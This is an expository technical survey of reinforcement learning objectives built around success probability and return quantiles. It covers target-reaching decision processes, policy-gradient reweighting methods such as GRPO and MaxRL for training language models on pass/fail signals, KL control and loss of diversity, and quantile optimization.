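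The idea is several decades old. White (1987), in *Utility, probabilistic constraints, mean and variance of discounted rewards*, used augmented states for discounted problems. Yu, Lin and Yan (1998) modeled the probability of first arriving at a target, and Lin, Wu and Kang (2003), in *Optimal Models with Maximizing the Probability of First Achieving Target Value*, presented the same kind of criterion as a way to guarantee performance with sufficiently high probability.

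### The cost of one extra number

The extra number can make the problem much harder. Xu and Mannor prove this by encoding the knapsack problem as a decision process. In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the question is whether some selection weighs at most W and is worth at least V. In the decision process, an agent considers the items one at a time. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent survives with probability 1/2^w, and otherwise suffers a loss so large that it can no longer reach V. Survival probabilities multiply, so an agent that takes items with a total weight of W survives with probability 1/2^W. A policy can therefore reach V with probability at least 1/2^W exactly when the knapsack problem has a solution. Since the knapsack problem is NP-hard, the target problem is too. An algorithm that always solved it quickly could also be used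 to quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast method.

The usual algorithm is still practical when the numbers are small. If rewards are whole numbers between −K and K and an episode has at most T steps, the total lies between −TK and TK. With 50 steps and rewards between −10 and 10, there are 1,001 possible totals, so the table has about a thousand entries for each original state. A large possible loss widens the range, but an algorithm can group all the totals from which the target is out of reach.

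When rewards aren't whole numbers, Xu and Mannor round each one down to a multiple of a small number δ, which lowers the total over T steps by less than Tδ. With 50 steps and δ = 0.1, the policy they compute is at least as likely to reach a total of 95 as any policy is to reach 100. Discounting usually makes rounding necessary even when the rewards are whole numbers, because dividing the remaining target by γ at each step usually leaves a number that isn't whole.

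Haase and Kiefer study policies that must keep a total cost within one or more limits with a given probability, which is the same problem with the signs reversed. Finding the policy most likely to reach a goal state takes polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Adding cost limits makes the problem EXP-complete in general, so no algorithm can avoid exponential time in the worst case. This is because a large limit can be written in few digits. A limit of 1,000,000 takes only seven, but the table may need a million copies of each state. Even when the policy is fixed, leaving no actions to choose, and no state can recur, calculating the chance of staying within a limit is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

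These are worst cases. A delivery company that measures its routes in minutes needs at most a few hundred entries per location.

### Learning to arrive on time

Once the remaining target is part of the state, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn the policy from simulated episodes. *R2L* (Farhi, 2025) does this for routing, where the aim is to reach a destination within a time budget. Each minute of travel earns a reward of −1, so a budget of 30 minutes is a target return of −30. The agent's state is its location and the time it has left.

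Farhi first uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the success probability for each state and action. After every step, it adjusts that estimate toward the estimate for the next state. The test network is a 5 × 5 grid of junctions. Each link has a random travel time, with an average between 1 and 5 and a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.5. Training covers many starting points and time budgets, so the agent can use a single table of estimates to choose its actions with any amount of time left.

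From the corner opposite the destination, the learned probability of arriving on time is below 0.5 for time budgets of 20 or less and close to 1 for 23 or more. The best direction can also depend on the time left. At the center of the grid, the policy moves down when less than about 17 units of time remain and right when more remain. Farhi interprets this as a switch from a shorter but riskier route to a longer, more reliable one. On larger grids, a version that uses a neural network instead of a table took about 44 minutes to train for 10 × 10 and 16.5 hours for 60 × 60 on one workstation.

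The experiments show that the algorithm settles on sensible policies, but they don't measure how much reliability it gains. Farhi doesn't compare it with a policy that minimizes average travel time, and leaves comparisons with existing routing methods to future work. On this network, any difference would also be small. A trip over eight links, the fewest possible from corner to corner, has a standard deviation of at most about 1.4, so the fastest route on average will usually be close to the most reliable one. A better test would include routes that are fast on most days but occasionally very slow.

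Farhi's recursion also mistakenly multiplies the probability by γ and passes on a remaining target of ρ − r instead of (ρ − r)/γ. This makes no difference when γ = 1, but the experiments use γ = 0.99. With that setting, an eight-link route that is certain to arrive on time gets a value of about 0.92 instead of 1, and a route with two extra links needs about a 2% higher chance of arriving on time to rank equally. Discounting creates a similar preference for speed in goal-reaching problems, but here the preference is for fewer links rather than less travel time. Setting γ to 1 would fix the mistake, and would be safe here because every episode ends when the time runs out.

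### Gambling when behind

The two-move example shows why people are wary of this objective. With a target of 10, the best policy gambles. Its expected return is at most 6.3, and it misses the target 49% of the time, whereas playing safe twice always returns 8. With one move left and more than 4 still needed to reach the target, the agent would gamble even if losing gave a reward of −10,000, because a small miss and a catastrophic one both count as failure.

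Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar (2021), in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, argue that taking more risk is correct when an agent is behind and only success matters. They study how to divide robots into teams when each team must meet a minimum requirement, such as carrying capacity, and the robots' abilities are uncertain. If a team's total capacity follows a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, its chance of meeting a requirement y is

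Φ((μ − y)/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When μ is above y, a smaller σ raises this probability. When μ is below y, a larger σ raises it. Suppose the requirement is 10. Among teams with an average capacity of 12, one with a standard deviation of 1 succeeds 98% of the time and one with a standard deviation of 4 only 69%. If the average is 8, the steady team succeeds 2% of the time and the variable one 31%. A cautious planner that always prefers the steady team makes failure almost certain in the second case.

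Rudolph and colleagues compare this with how animals look for food. An animal that can get enough from a dependable source should use it, but one that would starve on that source should try a more variable one. The same policy is cautious in one situation and reckless in another, while its objective stays the same. With objectives such as CVaR, the designer must instead fix a level of caution in advance.

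They tested the method on 100 simulated problems, each with three kinds of robot and three tasks, and maximized the lowest success probability among the tasks. The method generally met the requirements with higher probability than random assignment, a method based on average abilities, and a method that also penalized variance. This advantage follows partly from the choice of measure, since only their method was built to maximize that probability. Still, the results show that the methods based on averages and variance are poor substitutes, even though they aim to meet the same requirements.

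Whether gambling is a defect therefore depends on whether a near miss is as bad as a large one. Missing the last train by a minute is as bad as missing it by ten, so a traveler who is running late should take the risky shortcut. A sales team with a quarterly target usually shouldn't gamble, because its company would rather have 95% of the target than a small chance of all of it. If some failures are disasters, the designer can set a separate limit on their probability.

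### Choosing among equally successful policies

The objective has another weakness once the result is no longer in doubt. Suppose the robot from the delivery example follows A, B or C on each of two mornings and succeeds if its total return is at least 100. The best first choice is A, which meets the target on the first morning with probability 0.96. After a harmless failure, the robot can try A again, so the total probability of success is 0.96 + 0.039 × 0.96 = 0.997.

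If the first morning returns 100, B and C are both certain to succeed, because neither can lose anything. B's expected return is 73.6 and C's is 10, but they score the same under the objective. After a disaster on the first morning, the target is out of reach and all three policies score 0, so the objective gives the robot no reason to avoid a second disaster.

The usual fix is to break ties by expected return. The algorithm calculates q, discards every action that doesn't achieve the maximum in its augmented state, and then makes a second backward pass that maximizes expected return over the remaining actions. In the delivery example, the robot chooses B after a successful first morning. In the two-move example with a target of 10, an agent whose first gamble pays off plays safe on its second move, which raises its expected return from 6 to 6.3. With a target of 4, gambling first and then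 playing safe always reaches the target, but the tie-break selects playing safe twice because its expected return is 8 instead of 7.

Under this kind of strict priority, expected return matters only when two policies have exactly the same probability of success. A policy with a success probability of 0.5101 and an expected return of −1,000 still beats one with 0.51 and 6.3. Freire and Delgado describe this kind of priority in *GUBS* and propose scoring policies with a utility function instead. The function can give success a finite value, so that a tiny gain in probability no longer justifies a loss of any size, but someone has to choose that value.

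Xu and Mannor consider the reverse problem of maximizing expected return among policies whose success probability is at least some level α. Randomizing can help. In the two-move example with a target of 10 and α = 0.4, the best policy without randomizing is to gamble until one gamble succeeds, which has a success probability of 0.51 and an expected return of 6.3. If the first gamble fails, the agent can instead gamble again slightly less than half the time and otherwise play safe, which lowers the success probability to the required 0.4 and raises the expected return to 6.67. The general problem is also NP-hard, and the augmented state again makes it manageable when the rewards are small whole numbers.

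A third option, maximizing the average return of successful episodes alone, can go badly wrong because an agent can raise that average by deliberately failing whenever a success would bring a mediocre return. Baier and colleagues give an example in which half of all episodes go straight to the goal with a return of 1. In the other half, the agent can go to the goal for no reward, or first try any number of times for an extra 1, with a 50% chance of permanent failure on each try. If it goes to the goal at once, every episode succeeds and the average return is 0.5. Trying three times before going to the goal gives successful episodes their highest average return, 1.22, but cuts the success probability to 0.56. The best number of tries also depends on the return in the other half of episodes, which the agent can no longer reach. Comparing only policies with the highest possible success probability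 removes the incentive to fail.

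## Training a policy on success and failure alone

Backward calculation needs a table with an entry for every state, which is infeasible for a language model writing a proof because there are too many possible texts. Such a policy has to learn by sampling. It makes attempts, a checker marks each one 1 or 0, and each update shifts probability toward the attempts that passed. Developers now commonly train language models this way on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers.

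### The gradient of success probability

Let π(y) be the probability that the policy produces attempt y, such as a complete written answer, and let r(y) be the success signal for that attempt. The success probability on one problem is the total probability of all the successful attempts:

p = Σ π(y) r(y).

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, which are the numbers inside the model that determine π. The direction that raises p fastest is the gradient, ∇p. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y),

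∇p = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

The right-hand side is an average over attempts, so an algorithm can estimate it by making N attempts and averaging r∇log π over them. This is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. It needs no model of the environment, even when an attempt is a series of actions with random results in between, because the probabilities of those results don't depend on the policy's parameters and so drop out of the gradient.

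Now let g₊ be the average of ∇log π over successful attempts and g₋ its average over failures. Failures contribute nothing to the sum above, so ∇p = p g₊. The average over all attempts is zero, because probabilities always add up to 1, so p g₊ + (1 − p) g₋ = 0. Together these give

∇p = p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 and only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. In the simplest case, a single parameter sets the log-odds of success and g₊ − g₋ is always 1, so the gradient is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5.

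The same reasoning applies to the steps within an attempt. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) treats the value of a partly written solution as its chance of eventually reaching a correct answer. If that chance is 30% and the next word raises it to 50%, the word earns a credit of 0.2. REINFORCE gives every word in an attempt the same score, without measuring these credits directly, and relies on many attempts to average out the difference.

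Most practical methods replace the marks 1 and 0 with other weights. If a method multiplies ∇log π by u for successes and by −w for failures, its average update is

u p g₊ − w(1 − p) g₋ = (u + w)∇p.

If the attempts come from the current policy and the weights depend only on p, all of these methods update the policy in the same direction, on average, for any one problem. They differ in how large the update is for one problem compared with another, and in how noisy it is.

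### When every attempt gets the same mark

Methods for language models usually make a group of attempts at each problem and subtract the group's average mark from each one. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the best known, also divides by the standard deviation of the marks. If every attempt in a group passes, or every attempt fails, subtracting the average leaves zeros and the group has no effect on the policy. The chance that N attempts include both outcomes is

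1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N.

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% when the success probability p is 0.5, but only about 8% when p is 0.01 or 0.99. For policy A, with p = 0.96, it is 28%. Slow learning near p = 1 does little harm because the success probability has little room to rise, but near p = 0 it can leave a problem unsolved throughout training.

Even a group that contains both outcomes can be lopsided. Four successes in eight attempts give 16 success-failure pairs to compare, while one success gives only seven. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Prefix Sampling to bring lopsided groups closer to an even split. If one or two of the eight attempts passed, the method replays the opening of a successful attempt and the model continues from there. If six or seven passed, it replays the opening of a failed one.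 The method adjusts the length of the opening to keep the success rate near 50%, and it trains the model only on what the model does after the replay.

They compared training with and without this method on four models. Two were trained on programming and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the test set with the faulty tests that OpenAI audited. With the method, the 14-billion-parameter model matched the ordinary run's best score after 170 steps instead of 300, and in 66 hours instead of 133. Its best score was 0.295, against 0.274 for the ordinary run. The 32-billion-parameter model needed 290 steps instead of 410 to come within normal variation of the ordinary run's best. Two smaller models trained on mathematics needed 27% and 39% fewer steps. Each score is an average over eight evaluations, but not over repeated training runs, so luck in training could account for some of the difference.

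For the smallest model, helping only with hard problems shortened training from 211 steps to 186, while adjusting both hard and easy problems shortened it to 110. Prefix Sampling can't help with a problem that the model fails in all eight attempts, because there is no successful opening to replay. If the model's probability of success on each attempt is 0.01, all eight attempts fail 92% of the time.

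### Maximizing the average of log p

Another approach is to leave the attempts alone and give more weight to problems where success is rare. Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, maximize the average of log p over problems instead of the average of p. They call the method MaxRL. The gradient on each problem becomes

∇log p = ∇p / p.

Suppose a model solves one problem with probability p = 0.9 and another with p = 0.01. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p multiplied by 1/p, which is about 1.1 for the first problem and 100 for the second. Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 increases log p by 0.011, while raising it from 0.01 to 0.02 increases log p by 0.69. Both improvements increase the average of p by the same amount.

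Maximizing the average of log p instead of the average of p, where p is the probability of solving a problem, changes the priorities between problems. The best policy for a single problem stays the same, because log p rises whenever p does, and a model that could solve every problem with certainty would maximize both averages. The two objectives can favor different policies when progress on one problem limits success on another, or when training stops early. Suppose training on two problems could end with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01, or with 0.8 and 0.05. The first pair has the higher average, 0.455 against 0.425, but the second has the higher average logarithm, because averaging logarithms ranks the pairs by their product, and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 is larger than 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009.

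The product is the chance of solving both problems with one attempt at each. Statisticians call this the likelihood, and maximizing it is the standard way to train a classifier, so Tajwar and colleagues regard it as the principled objective for training on success and failure too. Whether it is the right objective depends on how people will use the model. Someone who makes one attempt at each problem and counts the solutions is better off with the first pair.

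The logarithm also has a connection to repeated attempts. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The standard series for the logarithm is

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …],

and (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Therefore

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½∇pass@2 + ⅓∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. MaxRL keeps the first T terms. The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)^(k−1) ∇p, so the terms form a geometric series, and their sum is

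[(1 − (1 − p)^T) / p] ∇p.

The weight in brackets is 1 when T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

Suppose K of the N attempts at a problem succeed. REINFORCE adds up ∇log π over the successes and divides by N. MaxRL divides by K instead, and makes no update if K = 0. When there is at least one success, the average over successes has an expected value of g₊, which equals ∇p/p. A group contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the expected update is exactly the formula above with T = N. More attempts reduce the noise in both methods, but in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to log p.

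The practical version subtracts the average of ∇log π over the whole group to reduce noise. It also skips groups without a success, which lowers T to N − 1. Each attempt's weight is then its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by that average. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of 7 and each failure gets −1. If seven succeed, each gets 1/7 and the failure still gets −1.

The table compares the weights that different methods place on ∇p. The values for GRPO assume a large group.

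| Method | Weight | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| MaxRL, 16 attempts | (1 − (1 − p)¹⁵)/p | 14 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Average of log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.1 | 1 |

GRPO gives a problem the model almost always solves as much weight as one it almost never solves. With 16 attempts per problem, MaxRL gives the rarely solved problem a weight of 14 instead of 100, because most groups of attempts at it contain no success. *SERA* (2026) notes that this shortfall is largest for the hardest problems and proposes giving them a larger share of a fixed total number of attempts.

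### How well the reweighting works

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where an algorithm can also maximize log p exactly. With enough attempts per image, MaxRL closely matched the exact method. REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting success rate, even with very many attempts.

They then trained a small model on a million different mazes, with between 4 and 128 attempts at each. They compared MaxRL with GRPO and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward. MaxRL did better with 4 attempts than RLOO did with 128, and better with 16 than GRPO did with 128.

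In the third experiment, models were trained on a fixed set of school mathematics problems for up to 50 passes. GRPO and RLOO reached their best single-attempt accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly, but it overtook them at around 30 passes and reached a higher peak.

Finally, they trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and evaluated both models on four test sets. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on single attempts. In seven of the eight combinations of model and test set, it also had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the original model. GRPO needed between 2.3 and 19.2 times as many attempts to do as well as MaxRL, assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct answer. Without a reliable checker, users wouldn't get that saving.

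*ANCORA* (2026) uses MaxRL's weights, but its early runs showed no large or consistent difference between using these weights and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Those runs were not a controlled comparison.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared many weightings on 25,000 competitive programming problems in *Don't Let Gains FADE* and found a drawback to concentrating on the hardest ones. The model rarely solves these problems, so each gradient estimate is noisy and few groups contribute anything. In their experiments, pass@1 and pass@100 were both highest when the weighting concentrated on problems that the model solved 30% to 50% of the time. They varied the factor in front of g₊ − g₋, using p(1 − p)^α, which peaks at p = 1/(1 + α). For a 7-billion-parameter model, α = 2 worked better than GRPO. For a 32-billion-parameter model, α = 1 was better, which puts the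 peak at 0.5. MaxRL's factor, about 1 − p, is highest for problems that the model almost never solves.

The paper's own method, FADE, starts with a high α and lowers it as the success rate rises. It also gives failures more weight once the model's answers become too uniform. FADE reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting on the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier on the larger one.

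If the best emphasis on hard problems varies, it makes sense to make it adjustable. *RL2ML* (Zheng, 2026) uses the weight p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training, and γ = 1 gives the average of log p. With γ = 0.5, the weights for p = 0.9 and p = 0.01 are 1.05 and 10. Values of γ above 1 favor hard problems even more than the logarithm does. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) covers a similar range with a temperature, without GRPO's large weights near p = 1.

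Like MaxRL, Zheng's method has an exact version for a finite group of attempts. It replaces p^(−γ) with the first N terms of its series in powers of 1 − p, which makes the objective a weighted sum of pass@1 to pass@N. To estimate its gradient without bias, the algorithm averages ∇log π over the K successes and multiplies the result by

Γ(N + γ) Γ(K + 1) / [Γ(N + 1) Γ(K + γ)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For one success in eight attempts, the multiplier is 0.125 when γ = 0, 0.39 when γ = 0.5, 1 when γ = 1 and 4.5 when γ = 2. The noise that comes from having only one successful attempt to learn from grows with the square of the multiplier, so it has about 20 times the variance at γ = 2 that it has at γ = 1.

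Zheng concludes that γ = 1 is a natural reference point but not always the best choice. The best γ depends on whether the final measure is pass@1 or pass@k, and on how easily training can change the success probability on each problem. Zheng supports these conclusions with proofs and stylized examples.

### Extending the logarithm to graded rewards

MaxRL needs a 0/1 signal. The Tail-Likelihood objective, which Ramasubramanian and colleagues used in the object-localization experiment, extends it to rewards between 0 and 1 by averaging over every threshold t:

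J = ∫₀¹ log P(reward > t) dt.

The gradient for each threshold t is weighted by 1/P(reward > t), so the thresholds that the policy rarely exceeds get the most weight. The gradient of J also equals the sum of ∇Best-of-k / k over all k, where Best-of-k is the expected highest reward among k attempts. With a 0/1 reward, Best-of-k is pass@k and the method becomes MaxRL.

To estimate the gradient, the algorithm divides one unit of credit at each threshold equally among the attempts whose rewards exceed it. Suppose three attempts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. All three split the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, so each gets 0.2/3 = 0.067. The upper two split the credit for thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5, which brings the middle attempt to 0.217. The best attempt gets all the credit from 0.5 to 0.9, for a total of 0.617. It therefore has about nine times the weight of the worst attempt, although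 its reward is only four and a half times as high.

Unlike MaxRL, this method can change which policy ranks highest on a single problem. Suppose one policy always earns 0.6 and another earns 1 or 0 with equal probability. The first has the higher expected reward. Under the Tail-Likelihood objective, the second scores log 0.5 = −0.69 and the first scores minus infinity, because it never exceeds any threshold above 0.6. The version for a finite group of attempts avoids the infinity, but with eight attempts it still ranks the second policy higher. The objective suits tasks where someone will make many attempts and keep the best. It is the opposite of CVaR, which depends only on the worst outcomes.

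Ramasubramanian and colleagues report large gains on tasks of this kind. Their method trained policies to navigate mazes from starting policies that succeeded 0.01% of the time, while methods based on average reward failed. When they trained a model to make programs faster, the best of its 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast, while models trained with GRPO and RLOO ended up copying the original program.

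### Imitating successful attempts

Success conditioning, the imitation method that Russo studies, is closely related to MaxRL. The gradient for imitating successes is the average of ∇log π over successful attempts, which equals the gradient of log p. MaxRL takes one step along this gradient and then samples new attempts, while success conditioning keeps training on the same successes until the policy matches them.

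Let Q(a) be the chance of success after action a, and V the average of Q over the current policy's choices. By Bayes' rule, the share of successes that used action a is

π₊(a) = π(a) Q(a) / V.

If the task has only one step, the success probability of this new policy is

Σ π₊(a) Q(a) = V + Var(Q)/V,

where Var(Q) is the variance of Q over the current policy's choices. The relative improvement is therefore Var(Q)/V². It can't be negative, and it is large only when the choice of action makes a large difference to the chance of success.

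If the delivery robot starts by choosing policies A, B and C equally often, it succeeds 62.7% of the time. After one round of success conditioning, it chooses A 51% of the time, B 49% and C never, and its success rate is 94.0%. A and B have similar success rates, though, so each round multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by only 0.96/0.92. The robot needs 108 rounds to reach the point where it chooses A 99% of the time. Russo gives an even slower case, in which two equally likely actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible improvement.

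Russo proves that in tasks with many steps, the relative improvement from each state is at least Var(Q)/V², so exact success conditioning never makes the policy worse. The same quantity is how far the policy moves, measured by the χ² divergence. Success conditioning maximizes a first-order estimate of the improvement, subject to a limit on this divergence that is set by how much the actions' success rates vary. So if the policy has hardly changed, a developer knows without running new attempts that it has hardly improved.

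This guarantee covers exact conditioning. A model that trains on a limited number of successes can only approximate it.

### Many best policies and a loss of diversity

For a language model with a consistent checker, a single round of exact success conditioning would produce a model that gives only correct answers, with the same relative probabilities as in the original model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model.

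If a problem has at least two correct answers, infinitely many policies succeed with probability p = 1, and the success signal alone doesn't distinguish between them. For example, one policy may always give the same correct answer, while another spreads its probability over all the correct answers. Maximizing log p doesn't help either, because log p = 0 for all of these policies.

The usual remedy, KL control, adds a penalty for moving away from the original model. Training then maximizes

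p − β KL(π ‖ original),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy multiplies the original probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. As β shrinks toward 0, this policy approaches the filtered model, which is the closest to the original of all the policies that are always correct.

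The effect of β depends on how often the original model succeeds. A 90% success rate requires a β of about 0.23 if the original model succeeds 10% of the time, and about 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target success rate and working out β from it.

The remedy can fail if the trained model cannot represent the filtered model. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, that are correct if the first and last symbols match. The trained model chooses each symbol by looking only at the one before it, so it can't check the last symbol against the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, although the filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

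A model with the same limits could stay much closer to the filtered model. Dymetman found the best fit by minimizing the divergence in the other direction, which is equivalent to training on the original model's correct answers, as in success conditioning. In this example, the resulting model kept more variety than the collapsed model but was correct only 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the original model and almost every time for the collapsed one. Dymetman presents the collapse under small β as a qualitative prediction for larger models, not a guarantee.

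Studies of real language models usually measure diversity by pass@k, averaged over many problems. On any one problem, pass@k depends only on the success probability p, so settling on a single correct answer can't lower it. The average can fall when training pushes p toward 0 on some problems while raising it on others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, so its average pass@1 is 0.3 and its average pass@16 is 0.997. If training moves the two success probabilities to 0.9 and 0, average pass@1 rises to 0.45 but average pass@16 falls to 0.5. This could happen if the model settles on an approach that works for the first problem and also uses it on the second, where it never works.

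Tajwar and colleagues observed this pattern with GRPO and RLOO, which drove the success rates on individual problems toward 0 and 1, while MaxRL kept them more spread out. They suspect that the large weight GRPO gives to nearly solved problems contributes to the effect, but they didn't test this. The decline matters when someone will make many attempts and can recognize a correct one. If only one attempt counts, the model with the higher pass@1 is better, no matter how little its answers vary.

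### Subtracting a quantile is not optimizing one

Some methods subtract the median or another quantile of a group's rewards instead of the average. These quantile baselines don't optimize a quantile of the return. Decugis and colleagues analyze them for 0/1 rewards. When most attempts fail, the median is 0, so each success has a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 0. When most attempts succeed, the median is 1, so each success has a weight of 0 and each failure a weight of −1.

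In the notation used earlier, u + w = 1 in both cases, so the average update is ∇p in both cases. The quantile determines whether successes or failures carry the signal, which affects the noise, but the objective is still the probability of success. Computing the median from the same attempts makes the update somewhat smaller when p is near 0.5 and leaves its direction unchanged. (For a general τ-quantile, Decugis and colleagues put the switch between the two cases at p = τ. By the usual definition it comes at p = 1 − τ, which is the same only for the median.)

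Optimizing a quantile requires numerical returns, because the quantile of a 0/1 signal stays constant except for a single jump as the probability of success rises. The algorithm also has to estimate how the quantile changes with the policy.

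## Optimizing a quantile of the return

A designer who maximizes success probability sets a threshold and finds out how often the agent can reach it. To maximize a quantile, the designer instead sets how often the agent must succeed, and the algorithm finds the highest threshold that the agent can reach that often. When τ = 0.1, this is the highest return that the agent can equal or beat in 90% of episodes.

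### Outcomes that people can rank but not price

Gilbert and Weng wanted an objective for tasks in which nobody can supply numerical rewards. For example, a person might rate a conversation with a machine as excellent, good or bad. A quantile of those ratings depends only on their order, so it can be found without assigning them numbers, as an average would require. If 95% of conversations under a policy are good or better, its 0.1-quantile is at least "good".

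Their method therefore treats each episode as ending in one of n outcomes, g₁ to gₙ, listed from worst to best. It also covers numerical returns if the state records the reward collected so far, because the final state then determines the return, and returns already have an order.

Gilbert and Weng's example of a service guarantee for most customers is Amazon, which reports optimizing the 99.9% quantile for its cloud services. That figure treats lower values as better, so when higher is better it corresponds to τ = 0.001. (Their footnote converts it to 0.01%, which would be a promise about 99.99% of cases.)

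They also argue that quantiles rank policies more robustly than averages do. An error in the value assigned to the best or worst outcome can't change the ranking as long as the outcomes are in the right order, but for the same reason, the size of a disaster doesn't affect it.

### Lower and upper quantiles

When there are only a few possible outcomes, a quantile can have two reasonable definitions. The lower τ-quantile, used so far, is the lowest outcome g for which the chance of g or worse is at least τ. The upper τ-quantile is the highest outcome g for which the chance of g or better is at least 1 − τ.

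In Gilbert and Weng's example, a policy reaches g₁, g₂ and g₃ with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The chance of g₁ or worse is 0.5, so the lower median is g₁. The chance of g₂ or better is also 0.5, so the upper median is g₂.

The lower and upper quantiles differ only when the probability of a return at or below some value is exactly τ. In the delivery example, policy A returns 0 or less with probability 0.04. At τ = 0.04, its lower quantile is 0 and its upper quantile is 100, so C is the best policy by the lower quantile and A is the best by the upper quantile. At τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.03, the two quantiles are equal for each of the three policies.

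### Searching for the threshold

If the designer already knew q\*, the best upper quantile that any policy can achieve, they could give a reward of 1 for any outcome at least as good as q\* and 0 for anything else, and train the agent to maximize the average reward. Some policy reaches q\* with probability at least 1 − τ, so the policy most likely to reach q\* does too, and its upper quantile is q\*. Gilbert and Weng's central step is to turn a quantile objective into a success objective in this way, with a threshold that the algorithm has to find.

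The search is simple because raising the threshold never increases the best success probability. The table shows the possible thresholds in the delivery example.

| Threshold | Highest success probability | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| −10,000 | 1 | A, B or C |
| 0 | 1 | B or C |
| 10 | 1 | C |
| 80 | 0.96 | A |
| 100 | 0.96 | A |

At τ = 0.1, the required success probability is 0.9. Every threshold in the table meets this requirement, so the search settles on the highest, 100, and A is the best policy. At τ = 0.03, the requirement rises to 0.97. Thresholds of 80 and 100 fall just short, so the search settles on 10, and only C, which always returns 10, reaches that threshold often enough. Under C the robot never leaves the depot, whereas under A it delivers 96% of its parcels, one percentage point below the requirement.

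The same search works on the earlier example with two moves, where "safe" adds 4 and "gamble" adds 10 with probability 0.3. The agent takes more risk as τ increases. The highest possible 0.1-quantile is 8, from playing safe twice. The highest median is 10, from gambling until a gamble succeeds, and the highest 0.95-quantile is 20, from gambling twice.

For the lower quantile, the chance of reaching the threshold must be strictly more than 1 − τ. The algorithm should minimize the chance of an outcome strictly worse than q\*. Minimizing the chance of q\* or worse can choose the wrong policy, even though the definition refers to the chance of q or worse. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with three outcomes. One policy ends in the worst outcome half the time and the best half the time. Another ends in the middle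 outcome 60% of the time and the best 40%. The second policy is better by the lower median, which is the middle outcome for the second and the worst outcome for the first. But the first has the smaller chance of the middle outcome or worse, 50% against 60%.

### When the best plan stops looking best

Quantiles are harder to optimize than averages partly because the quantile of a mix of policies isn't generally the average of their quantiles. Policy A's 0.1-quantile is 100 and C's is 10. If the robot follows A on half its mornings and C on the other half, the 0.1-quantile over all mornings is 10, although the average of the two quantiles is 55. The 0.1-quantile is 100 if the robot follows C on fewer than one morning in 16, and 10 if it follows C more often. An algorithm therefore can't calculate the quantile at one state by averaging the quantiles at the next states, as the Bellman equation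 does for expected return.

The other difficulty is that the best plan at the start may no longer look best later. In the jammed-door example, where the door jams on 7% of mornings, the best plan at the start of the morning is to stay in, but A looks best once the door has opened.

Gilbert and Weng describe three responses from decision theory. A consequentialist agent always follows the plan that looks best now, so it goes out. A resolute agent keeps to the plan that was best at the start, so it stays in. A sophisticated agent chooses in advance a compromise that is reasonably good from every later point of view. Gilbert and Weng choose the resolute approach, because an agent that keeps replanning can do badly by its own original standard. For example, a robot that always goes out when the door opens has a 0.1-quantile of 0 for the whole morning, when it could have had 10.

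The inconsistency arises only if the robot searches for a new threshold after the door opens. At the start of the morning, the chance of a return of 80 or more is at most 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.893, just below the required 0.9, so the best threshold is 10. If the robot keeps that threshold after the door opens, staying in is still the best choice, because C reaches 10 every time and A only 96% of the time. With a fixed threshold, the problem is ordinary maximization of the probability of success, and backward calculation works.

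Resolute choice can still be hard to defend to an operator who can see that the door is open, because the robot stays inside on account of a jam that could have happened but didn't.

### Learning the threshold and the policy together

An agent that learns by trial and error starts out knowing neither the best threshold nor the probabilities. Gilbert and Weng's algorithm, QQ-learning (short for quantile Q-learning), learns the threshold and the policy at the same time. It keeps a number θ that marks a position in the ordered list of outcomes, and a table of estimated values for each state, action and time step. Each learning step has four parts:

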